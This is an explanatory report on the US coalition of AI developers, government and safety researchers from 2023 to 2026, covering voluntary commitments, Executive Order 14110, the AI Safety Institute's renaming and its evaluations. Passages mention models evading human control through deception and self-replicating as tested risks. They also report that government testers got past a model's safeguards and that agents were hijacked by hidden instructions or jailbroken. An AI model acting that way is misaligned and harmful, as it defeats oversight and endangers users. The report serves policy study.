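# The Breakdown of the US Coalition of AI Developers, Government and Safety Researchers after 2025

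## Who worked together on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 2024, and on what terms?

In 2023 and 2024, the leading American AI companies, the federal government and AI safety researchers built a common system for managing the risks of the most capable AI models. The main companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, were frontier developers, meaning firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Companies made public safety promises at the White House. President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models, and a new federal office began to examine models before their release. The three groups were a loose coalition that cooperated on one area of policy and had no membership list or founding document.

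Much of this system broke down in 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January, his administration renamed the testing office in June and then published an AI Action Plan centred on competition, and several companies lobbied to block state AI laws. In 2026 the government expanded its testing of frontier models again, on different terms. One can read this history as a real partnership that a new administration damaged, or as three groups cooperating only while it suited each of them. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the groups had agreed to and how firmly they had committed to it.

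### What each partner brought

The companies' main contribution was access to unreleased models, which nobody else could supply. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), as the testing office was then called, said in July 2024 that her staff would rely on companies showing what was "under the hood". The institute was not a regulator, so it could only encourage them to do so, according to Communications Daily's *AI Safety Institute 'Cultivating Environment of Safety'* (2024). In return, the companies got expert feedback, a say in future standards and a national counterpart. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, valued having a national counterpart. He welcomed federal testing in a statement quoted in SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, and called it important that this happen "at the national level". OpenAI was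 opposing a California safety bill at the time.

The government supplied legal authority and a venue. It placed the AISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and has no regulatory power. It also gathered a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups around the institute. The consortium began in February 2024 with over 200 members, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science policy group that belonged to it. Officials gained a view of a technology that they neither built nor controlled. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, Kelly described the aim as assessing and mitigating the risks of advanced models so that the country could enjoy their benefits.

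Safety researchers contributed staff, testing methods and ideas about risk. One of their more unusual worries, that a model might copy itself to other machines, appears by name in the White House commitments of 2023. Several test sets that the AISI later used were public benchmarks by outside researchers. A former AISI staff member recalled on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, that Paul Christiano was one of the institute's earliest recruits. He had worked at OpenAI and helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers. His career shows how much company staff and safety researchers overlapped. In return, the researchers gained influence. A White House document now contained their concerns, and some of them had federal posts and early access to models.

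Outside money also helped to staff the government. Rob Reich, a political scientist who worked at the institute full time from April 2024 to January 2025, explained in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, that US law lets outside bodies, often universities or foundations, pay for people to become full-time federal employees. This lets a new office hire quickly, but it also means that the ordinary federal budget doesn't pay for some of its experts.

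### The voluntary commitments of 2023

The coalition's first joint product was a set of voluntary commitments, public promises about safety that no law enforced. Seven companies made them in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, but xAI never did.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises by AI companies, grouped under safety, security and trust. Companies would have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models (attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour). They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. They would work toward sharing information on risks with each other and with governments, guard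 their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other promises concern marking AI-generated images and sound, publishing reports on what models can and cannot do, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

In the July version, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies also did not promise to give the government models before release. Reich recalled that the White House had negotiated with chief executives for voluntary pre-release access, chiefly to test for national security dangers such as biological and chemical weapons. The published promise was looser, covering "external" red-teaming with independent experts and engagement with governments "as appropriate". If Reich's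 account is right, the most valuable part of the bargain rested on an understanding with a few executives until the AISI put some of it in writing a year later.

Both sides presented the commitments as a stopgap, and nobody created a body to monitor compliance. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House wrote that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House (2023) said it was urgently pursuing regulatory action.

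It is therefore hard to establish whether the companies kept their word. The most thorough attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives two different averages for this area, 17% and 22.9%, and only the lower one is consistent with its company scores.

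These numbers measure public disclosure, so they may miss steps that companies took privately. A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence. Apart from promising public reports, the companies had not committed to publishing how they complied, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. The method could also score companies too high. Developers of text-only models got full credit for marking images and audio, which their models could not produce, and the scorers credited any constructive step even if the same company also did something that undermined the commitment.

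The gap between groups of companies is more informative than the average. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that the largest developers founded in July 2023, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' existing business practices better. This is plausible, and it would mean that the White House changed companies' behaviour less than the scores suggest, since they may have promised roughly what they were already inclined to do. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier check that points the same way. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories after a year what they had done, and found more evidence of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking than of sharing information or inviting outside scrutiny.

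### The executive order and the institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its best-known provision used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety test results, training plans and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department. The order was the only part of the coalition's joint work that placed a legal duty on companies, but any later president could revoke it by signing another.

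In the same week the Department of Commerce (2023) announced the AISI, which would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers environments in which to study new risks. Kelly became its director and Elham Tabassi of NIST its chief technology officer in February 2024. That autumn, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (Department of Commerce, 2024) credited the institute with a consortium of about 280 members, guidance on managing risks, agreements with two developers and one completed test of an unreleased model. A National Security Memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the centre of the whole government's testing of advanced models.

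Congress provided modest funding for the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, up to $10 million in the fiscal 2024 spending bill. The majority leader's office called this a "down payment" in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First of Its Kind Funding*. Two Democratic and two Republican senators praised the funding in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

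But Congress had funded the institute without passing a law to establish it. In July 2024 fifty groups asked the Senate Commerce Committee to establish the AISI in law, and in October more than 60 organisations asked the leaders of both chambers to do the same. The Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, organised the October letter (ITI and ARI, 2024). Its signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as three safety groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR AI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Committees in both chambers had already advanced bipartisan bills to do this, but neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

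### The testing agreements of August 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic made the most substantial promise of access on 29 August 2024, when each signed a memorandum of understanding with the AISI. According to NIST's announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with each company on ways to measure capabilities and reduce risks, and would suggest safety improvements together with the UK AI Safety Institute.

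NIST's announcement gives no duration, penalty or procedure for leaving. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The company or the institute could therefore stop cooperating at any time without breaking the law, and the institute had no power to hold back a release, whatever it found.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed the memoranda, although Kelly had spoken weeks earlier of commitments from all the leading developers to work with her institute. Wang and colleagues found that, because of these memoranda, the two were the only companies of the 16 to score on sharing information with government. Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* contrasts the agreements with a remark that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made to Politico in April 2024. He said that testing before release was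 "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

The British institute started first, testing an earlier version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. It passed the results to the Americans under an agreement the two governments had made in April, MeriTalk reported. The institutes' first joint test was of the upgraded Sonnet of October 2024. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they ran separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The model solved 32.5% of the 40 public hacking challenges the Americans set, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. It did much worse than human experts on most biology questions, though it sometimes surpassed them when the testers gave it bioinformatics software. Both institutes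 got past the version of the safeguards they tested, which was consistent with earlier research on other models.

A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December, covering the same areas except safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the AISI brought in specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for the hacking tests, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for the biology tests. The model solved 45% of the same hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. Most of the extra successes were in cryptography. In the British set, it did worse than the best comparison model on apprentice-level tasks.

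In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. Staff had limited time with the model. They ran trial versions of the tests, fixed problems that were hampering the model and then ran the full set, and they expected real users to find further ways to improve its performance and defeat its safeguards. The companies received the findings before release, while the public received them four weeks after release for Sonnet and about two weeks after for o1. NIST mentioned no postponed release in its accounts of the two tests. Federal testing in 2024 provided a technical service to developers and helped officials learn, but it carried no power of approval.

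The legal position of the four products at the end of 2024 was as follows.

| Product | Legal force | Funding | What it would take to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments (July 2023) | None | None; companies bore their own costs | A company stops honouring them |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Binding on agencies; required reports from developers | No money of its own | A later president's signature |
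| AISI (announced November 2023) | An office within NIST, with no regulatory power and no founding statute | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 | A decision by the Commerce Department, or by Congress to stop paying |
| Testing agreements (August 2024) | Memoranda, not legally binding | The institute's own staff and budget | Withdrawal by the company or the institute |

The voluntary commitments had the least legal force, but they were not the easiest to end. A president could revoke the executive order immediately, but he had no power to repeal the commitments, and Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid them when the order was revoked. However, such promises can also lapse without anyone announcing it.

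### Shared knowledge and shared interests

The partners' joint tests are an example of co-production, a term that the scholar Sheila Jasanoff developed for the idea that people create knowledge about a technology and the institutions that govern it in one process, so that each shapes the other. The White House and the companies named biology and hacking as dangers in 2023, and the government then built an institute that measured models' skill in both. The institute's scores became part of what officials knew about frontier models, and the need for better scores drew security and health agencies into the work. Bias was also on the 2023 list, but neither joint test measured it, and a differently designed institute would have produced different knowledge about the same models.

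The safety researchers fit the political scientist Peter Haas's description of an epistemic community fairly well. Such a community is a network of experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about the causes of a problem, and whom governments consult when they are uncertain. Many of the researchers believed that capable models could help people build weapons or could escape human control, and they wanted models tested for these abilities before release. When the US government recruited Christiano, it was turning to this network for expertise it lacked.

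The coalition as a whole was broader. Lockheed Martin and the National Retail Federation signed the October 2024 letter alongside the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and it is unlikely that they shared a theory of how AI might go wrong. The letter gave reasons that all of them could accept: American competitiveness, national security, and the risk of "letting other countries write the rules". It did not mention catastrophe. Such arguments attract a wide range of signatories, but a government that cared about competition and had little interest in safety could accept them all and still want a different institute.

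### How to tell a partnership from an alliance

A durable partnership continues when a partner's leaders or interests change, because laws, budgets or routines hold it in place. A contingent alliance lasts only while the partners' separate interests coincide. Those interests mostly coincided in 2023 and 2024, so either kind of cooperation would have looked the same. Determining which kind it was therefore also requires evidence of what held the cooperation together or what happened to it later.

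The most obvious test is whether the cooperation survives a change of government. An office or an agreement can keep its parties and change its purpose, so the cooperation must also keep enough of its original aim that the earlier partners would recognise it. A spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as "ongoing" in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but the government had renegotiated them to match the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan.

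A harder test is whether cooperation lasts when it requires sacrifice. A company might have to delay a release, lose a contract or accept a binding rule it would rather avoid. An administration might have to quarrel with an industry whose investment it wants. The 2024 arrangements required little sacrifice, since the companies kept control of their release dates and got free expert testing. If cooperation survived a change of government but ended once it required sacrifice, that would suggest the partners' interests had happened to line up again, as expected in a contingent alliance.

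By the end of 2024 the AISI had one appropriation and no founding statute. A statute would have obliged a hostile administration to go to Congress before abolishing the institute, and a regular budget would have let it hire and plan beyond the year. The lack of both is evidence against the arrangement's durability, but it is not conclusive. An arrangement can last without a law behind it if agencies come to depend on the tests and companies build them into their release schedules. Two joint tests in two months are too few to show that this was happening.

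The remaining test is whether the coalition could outlast particular people, and it depended on only a few. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce secretary, helped secure the voluntary commitments, announced the institute and chose its director. Kelly had helped write the executive order, as Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2024) noted, before she led the office that came out of it. A handful of chief executives had agreed to the idea of early access. To pass this test, cooperation would have to continue under a secretary who had negotiated none of it and a director who had no part in designing it.

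## What did revoking the 2023 executive order end, and what did it leave in place?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the only legal duty that the coalition had placed on developers. Most of the coalition's other work was not based on the order, so it was not directly affected.

### How the reporting duty worked

Biden's 36-page order gave federal agencies tasks on subjects from civil rights to critical infrastructure, but the part that mattered most to frontier developers was a short reporting requirement. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters and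 a high level of skill at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model that met this definition was covered even if it had safeguards against misuse.

Companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model weights, and how they protected both the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. These provisions did not require companies to run tests, or to wait for government approval before releasing a model.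 Owners of large computing clusters also had to disclose the clusters' location and total computing power.

Nobody can measure a model's dangers before it exists, so the order used computing power as a proxy for them. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The duty also covered computing clusters whose machines shared one data centre and a fast network and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real training runs are slower.

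Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed quarterly reporting in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, companies would notify the Bureau of any qualifying training runs or clusters planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. A company that no longer qualified would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

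*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, summarised a version of the rule that was still a proposal in November 2024. No final version appears to have followed before Trump took office. The order had therefore produced one compulsory round of reporting but no permanent rule.

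### Which models would have triggered a report?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates how many operations developers used to train well-known models. Three of its estimates compare with the threshold as follows.

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Share of the 10²⁶ threshold | Above it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% | No |
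| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 64% | Probably not |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460% | Yes |

GPT-4 came out before the order existed, so its case is hypothetical. Epoch calls its GPT-4 estimate low-precision, but the true figure would have to be almost five times higher to put the model over the threshold. GPT-4.5 is less certain, because its estimate is also low-precision and the true figure would only have to be 1.6 times higher. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is low-precision too, with a range of about three times in either direction. The Grok-3 estimate is high-precision.

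In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model that its researchers believed had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok-3 was the first model in the organisation's data to exceed that threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok-3 came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order.

The order could have covered Grok-3, because its reporting duty applied to planned and current training, and xAI had almost certainly begun such a large run before the order was revoked on 20 January. Under the proposed quarterly rule, xAI would have had to notify Commerce by 15 January at the latest. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had sent questions at once, xAI's answers about security and test results would have been due in mid-February, around the time of Grok-3's release. It is not public whether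 xAI reported anything under the order itself, because the Defense Production Act generally forbids Commerce to disclose such information.

The revocation mattered most for xAI. The company had made no White House commitment and had no testing agreement, so the order had been its only obligation to share test results with the government.

### From the revocation to the Paris speech

Trump's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked Biden's AI order along with 77 other presidential actions. The AI order was 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening paragraphs criticise diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but give no reason specific to AI.

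The same document required two White House policy directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. It also gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's National Security Memoranda to rescind. The memorandum of October 2024, which had put the AISI at the centre of federal testing, was therefore under review but still in force.

Trump gave an AI-specific explanation on 23 January in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The order (Federal Register, 2025) made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump told his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser to look for actions under Biden's order that might obstruct this aim. Agencies then had to suspend,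 revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda, and the advisers 180 days to submit what became the AI Action Plan.

EO 14179 describes Biden's policies as barriers without naming a project they had stopped or a cost they had imposed. It directed officials to identify those barriers, but the president had already revoked the 2023 order. The revocation therefore looks more like a change of political direction than a decision based on an assessment of the reporting duty.

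Vice President JD Vance explained the new direction more fully at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the subject of an earlier summit in the series. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warns that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it is taking off, and promises that American AI will lead the world, stay free of ideological bias and create jobs.

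Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", but he shared some of the 2023 coalition's concerns. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". The White House commitments had also asked companies to guard their model weights, so both administrations could support security against foreign rivals.

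### What ended and what remained

The revocation affected the order's parts differently, depending on whether the work was continuing and whether it had another legal basis.

| Part of the 2023–24 system | What it rested on | Position after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report training runs, test results and clusters | The order, using the Defense Production Act | Ended at once |
| Quarterly reporting rule | A proposal to carry out the order | Had not taken effect, and lost the order behind it |
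| Mandatory survey of January 2024 | The order, using the same Act | Already completed |
| NIST guidance on managing AI risks | Tasks the order gave to NIST | Already published, but open to revision |
| AISI | A Commerce Department decision and money from Congress | Continued |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Memoranda between each company and the AISI | Continued |
| Voluntary commitments | Companies' promises, first made before the order | Continued, still without enforcement |

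Besides the reporting duty, the revocation ended recurring tasks, such as a yearly assessment of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure. It did not undo finished work, such as published documents, but EO 14179 put that work under review. The revocation also left the two budget office memoranda in place, but Trump ordered their revision three days later.

The AI Safety Institute was legally separate from the order. Biden's instructions on testing and standards went to NIST and did not name the institute, so Trump could revoke the order without closing the institute. In practice the two were connected, because companies were supposed to report red-team results based on NIST's guidance, and the institute was NIST's main source of expertise on frontier models. Once that reporting duty ended, the institute depended entirely on companies' consent for access to unreleased models.

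The government also kept the power to demand information. Commerce had used authority that the Defense Production Act gives the president, which a 2012 executive order delegated to the department. Trump left that order in force. His administration had withdrawn Biden's instruction to survey AI developers, but without new legislation it could still have surveyed them as the Bureau regularly surveys other industries important to defence.

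### The arguments for revoking the order

The administration's main complaint was that the order burdened innovation. When the Commerce Department justified its reporting rule in the Federal Register in 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one full-time employee. This is a very small burden for companies that spend many millions of dollars on a single training run.

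These were the agency's own figures, and the burden would probably have grown. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Biden's order let Commerce change the technical conditions but did not require it to raise the threshold at any particular rate.

Some safety advocates also wanted to expand the duties. Chaudhry's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, asked for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for company employees and a registry of chips. Opponents could reasonably worry that a small paperwork duty would grow into a larger system of supervision, but the administration could have kept the existing duty and refused to extend it.

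Vance also argued in Paris that safety rules can protect powerful companies from competition, and that politicians should ask who benefits when a "massive incumbent" asks for regulation. That is a sensible question about rules with high fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily than a start-up, but the reporting duty was a poor example of such a rule. The Bureau described every company above the thresholds as a well-resourced technology firm, so the start-ups and graduate students whom Vance promised to protect would have had nothing to report. The best support for his argument is xAI, which Elon Musk founded only in 2023 and which was the first developer known to have exceeded the reporting threshold, but a newcomer that could afford such a large training run could also afford the paperwork.

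The charge of ideological bias concerned a different part of the order. Biden had made equity and civil rights one of its eight guiding principles and had warned that badly designed AI could deepen discrimination. The new administration saw this as a social agenda. As examples, Vance cited image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women.

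Those pictures came from image generators. The required reports were mainly about dangerous capabilities and security, and the reporting provisions set no rules for how a company's model should portray history. Trump could have removed the equity provisions and kept the reporting duty, so the complaint about bias cannot by itself explain why he revoked the whole order.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

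The strongest legal objection to Biden's order was that it used the Defense Production Act beyond its purpose. Congress passed the Act in 1950 to secure supplies for national defence, but frontier models are mostly commercial products. Opponents of the order had made this argument before Trump took office, but he did not repeat it in either of his January orders.

Commerce defended the reporting requirement by citing the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to require reports from any person where necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and help with critical infrastructure. Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI and would need frontier models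 to remain competitive. It concluded that the government had to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable and secure enough for defence work, and what an enemy could do with them.

This argument is convincing for a survey of who has the necessary computers and which models they plan to build, but weaker for reports on whether a model can copy itself. Commerce answered that the government might need to invest in countering such dangers. By that reasoning, almost any serious risk from AI could become a question about defence supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said in its public announcement that the information was vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds closer to safety regulation than to a study of industrial capacity.

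Biden had used only the Defense Production Act's power to collect information. He had not told companies what to produce or given officials a veto over releases. This made the legal case for a single survey fairly good, but a permanent duty to report on safety was more open to challenge. Neither the courts nor Congress had settled the question when the order was revoked.

### How the developers responded

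No public statement about the revocation can be found from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. The praise on record came from other organisations and was for Vance's speech. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precautionary regulation. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the move away from safety a "much-needed paradigm shift". The Chamber is a general business lobby, so its approval does not show what any frontier developer thought.

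There is no public sign that any of the developers tried to save the reporting duty, and their silence is difficult to interpret. They may have been glad to lose the duty, or unwilling to criticise a new president over a rule that Commerce had not finished. They may also have cared little, since no publicly known model had yet crossed the threshold. But several of them had campaigned for another part of the system by signing the October 2024 letter in support of the AISI. That support fits their interests well, since working with the institute was voluntary and reporting under the order was mandatory.

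## What changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed?

The AI Safety Institute outlasted Biden's order because it was based on a decision by the Commerce Department, which could also change it without asking Congress. On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its tasks. It stayed inside NIST and kept the job of testing models for dangerous capabilities, but lost much of its wider safety work. Lutnick also gave it the task of defending American technology against foreign regulation. The office kept publishing its tests for another year, until White House officials told it to stop.

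### The months before the renaming

The institute's future had been in doubt since January. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February 2025, and Reuters reported that none of its staff would join the American delegation to the Paris summit. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. This threatened the institute more than NIST's older laboratories, because new offices have a higher share of recent hires. The institute still existed in June, but its staff had spent the spring without a permanent director and with little job security.

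In early March, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent a new research agreement to the outside scientists who worked with the institute through its consortium. Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". NIST also removed language encouraging work on models that discriminate by race, gender or age, and on ways to trace where digital content comes from. The new wording closely followed Trump's January order on AI. However, the agreement applied only to partners and did not stop the institute's own staff from testing models.

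The institute was also still taking on partners in February 2025, when it announced a joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). So the new administration was willing to let the institute continue some technical work with industry, even while its staff faced dismissal.

### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

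The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) set out six groups of tasks for CAISI. The table compares them with what Commerce and NIST had announced or done in 2023 and 2024.

| Function | AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, from June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | Memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic | Agreements with developers and with outside evaluators | Kept and widened |
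| Capability tests | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security | Kept, with a narrower purpose |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Joint tests of hacking and biology; chemical risks also on the agenda | All three named as examples of the risks to focus on | Kept |
| Guidelines and standards | Testing, safety and the authentication of AI-generated content | Security of AI systems, and voluntary standards | Kept for security; authentication dropped |
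| Work with universities and civil society | Part of the stated mission | Not mentioned; CAISI is industry's main contact in government | Dropped from the mandate |
| Work with other agencies | Security and health agencies helped with tests | Defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept, with more weight on security |
| Foreign models | No stated task | Tests for capability, hidden flaws and foreign influence, and studies of who uses the models | Added |
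| Foreign regulation | Cooperation with allies on common approaches | Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary" rules | Added |

CAISI kept most of the institute's testing role. Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Tests can show fairly easily whether a model is skilled at hacking or biology. In 2025 it was much harder to demonstrate the danger that a model might evade human control, which Biden's order had named. The wording therefore favoured risks that officials already knew how to measure, though it did not exclude others.

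Lutnick justified the change by complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute was not a regulator, so his complaint makes more sense as a criticism of Biden's AI policy in general. The institute had already been doing most of the tasks he then assigned it.

The clearest break with the old institute was the task of opposing foreign regulation. When Gina Raimondo appointed the institute's senior staff in April 2024, she spoke of working "in lockstep with our allies" (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). CAISI was instead to represent American interests against foreign rules and secure American dominance of international standards. This is in tension with its testing work, since other governments have less reason to trust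 an evaluator that also lobbies them. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the old institute had already talked to allied nations about a level playing field for companies that operate globally. Lutnick made this secondary interest a formal and more combative task.

Civil society lost its place in the mandate, though that place had never been very secure. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, contrasts CAISI's role as industry's main contact with the institute's earlier promise to work with academics and civil society as well. Oduro works at Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology, and took part in the first planning workshop in November 2023. She had asked for every working group to address concerns such as bias, but NIST did not take this up, and a proposed group on society and technology became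 one on safety and security. By her account, officials were already narrowing the agenda under Biden.

The consortium around the office changed similarly but more slowly. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The new name dropped "safety", but the six new task groups included ones on risks and impacts, the bias and limitations of generative tools, and chemical and biological security. It is hard to tell how much of the earlier work this continued, because NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or results.

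Observers disagreed about what the renaming meant. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His group had helped to organise the October 2024 letter supporting the institute, so it had a reason to welcome whatever survived. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article a month after the announcement, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. Carson's reading fits CAISI's testing tasks and Carvao's fits its tasks concerning foreign governments and the public, but neither had much of CAISI's work to judge by.

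### The evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its best-known evaluation on 30 September 2025. Its staff compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. Trump's AI Action Plan had asked for this kind of work two months earlier.

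| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on leading American models |
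| Resistance to a common jailbreak | The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests; the American models answered 8% |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer, and an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's safeguards. Both tests continued the kind of safeguards work the institute had done in 2024. The gap between 94% and 8% is large enough to matter in practice, particularly for businesses building products on DeepSeek's models.

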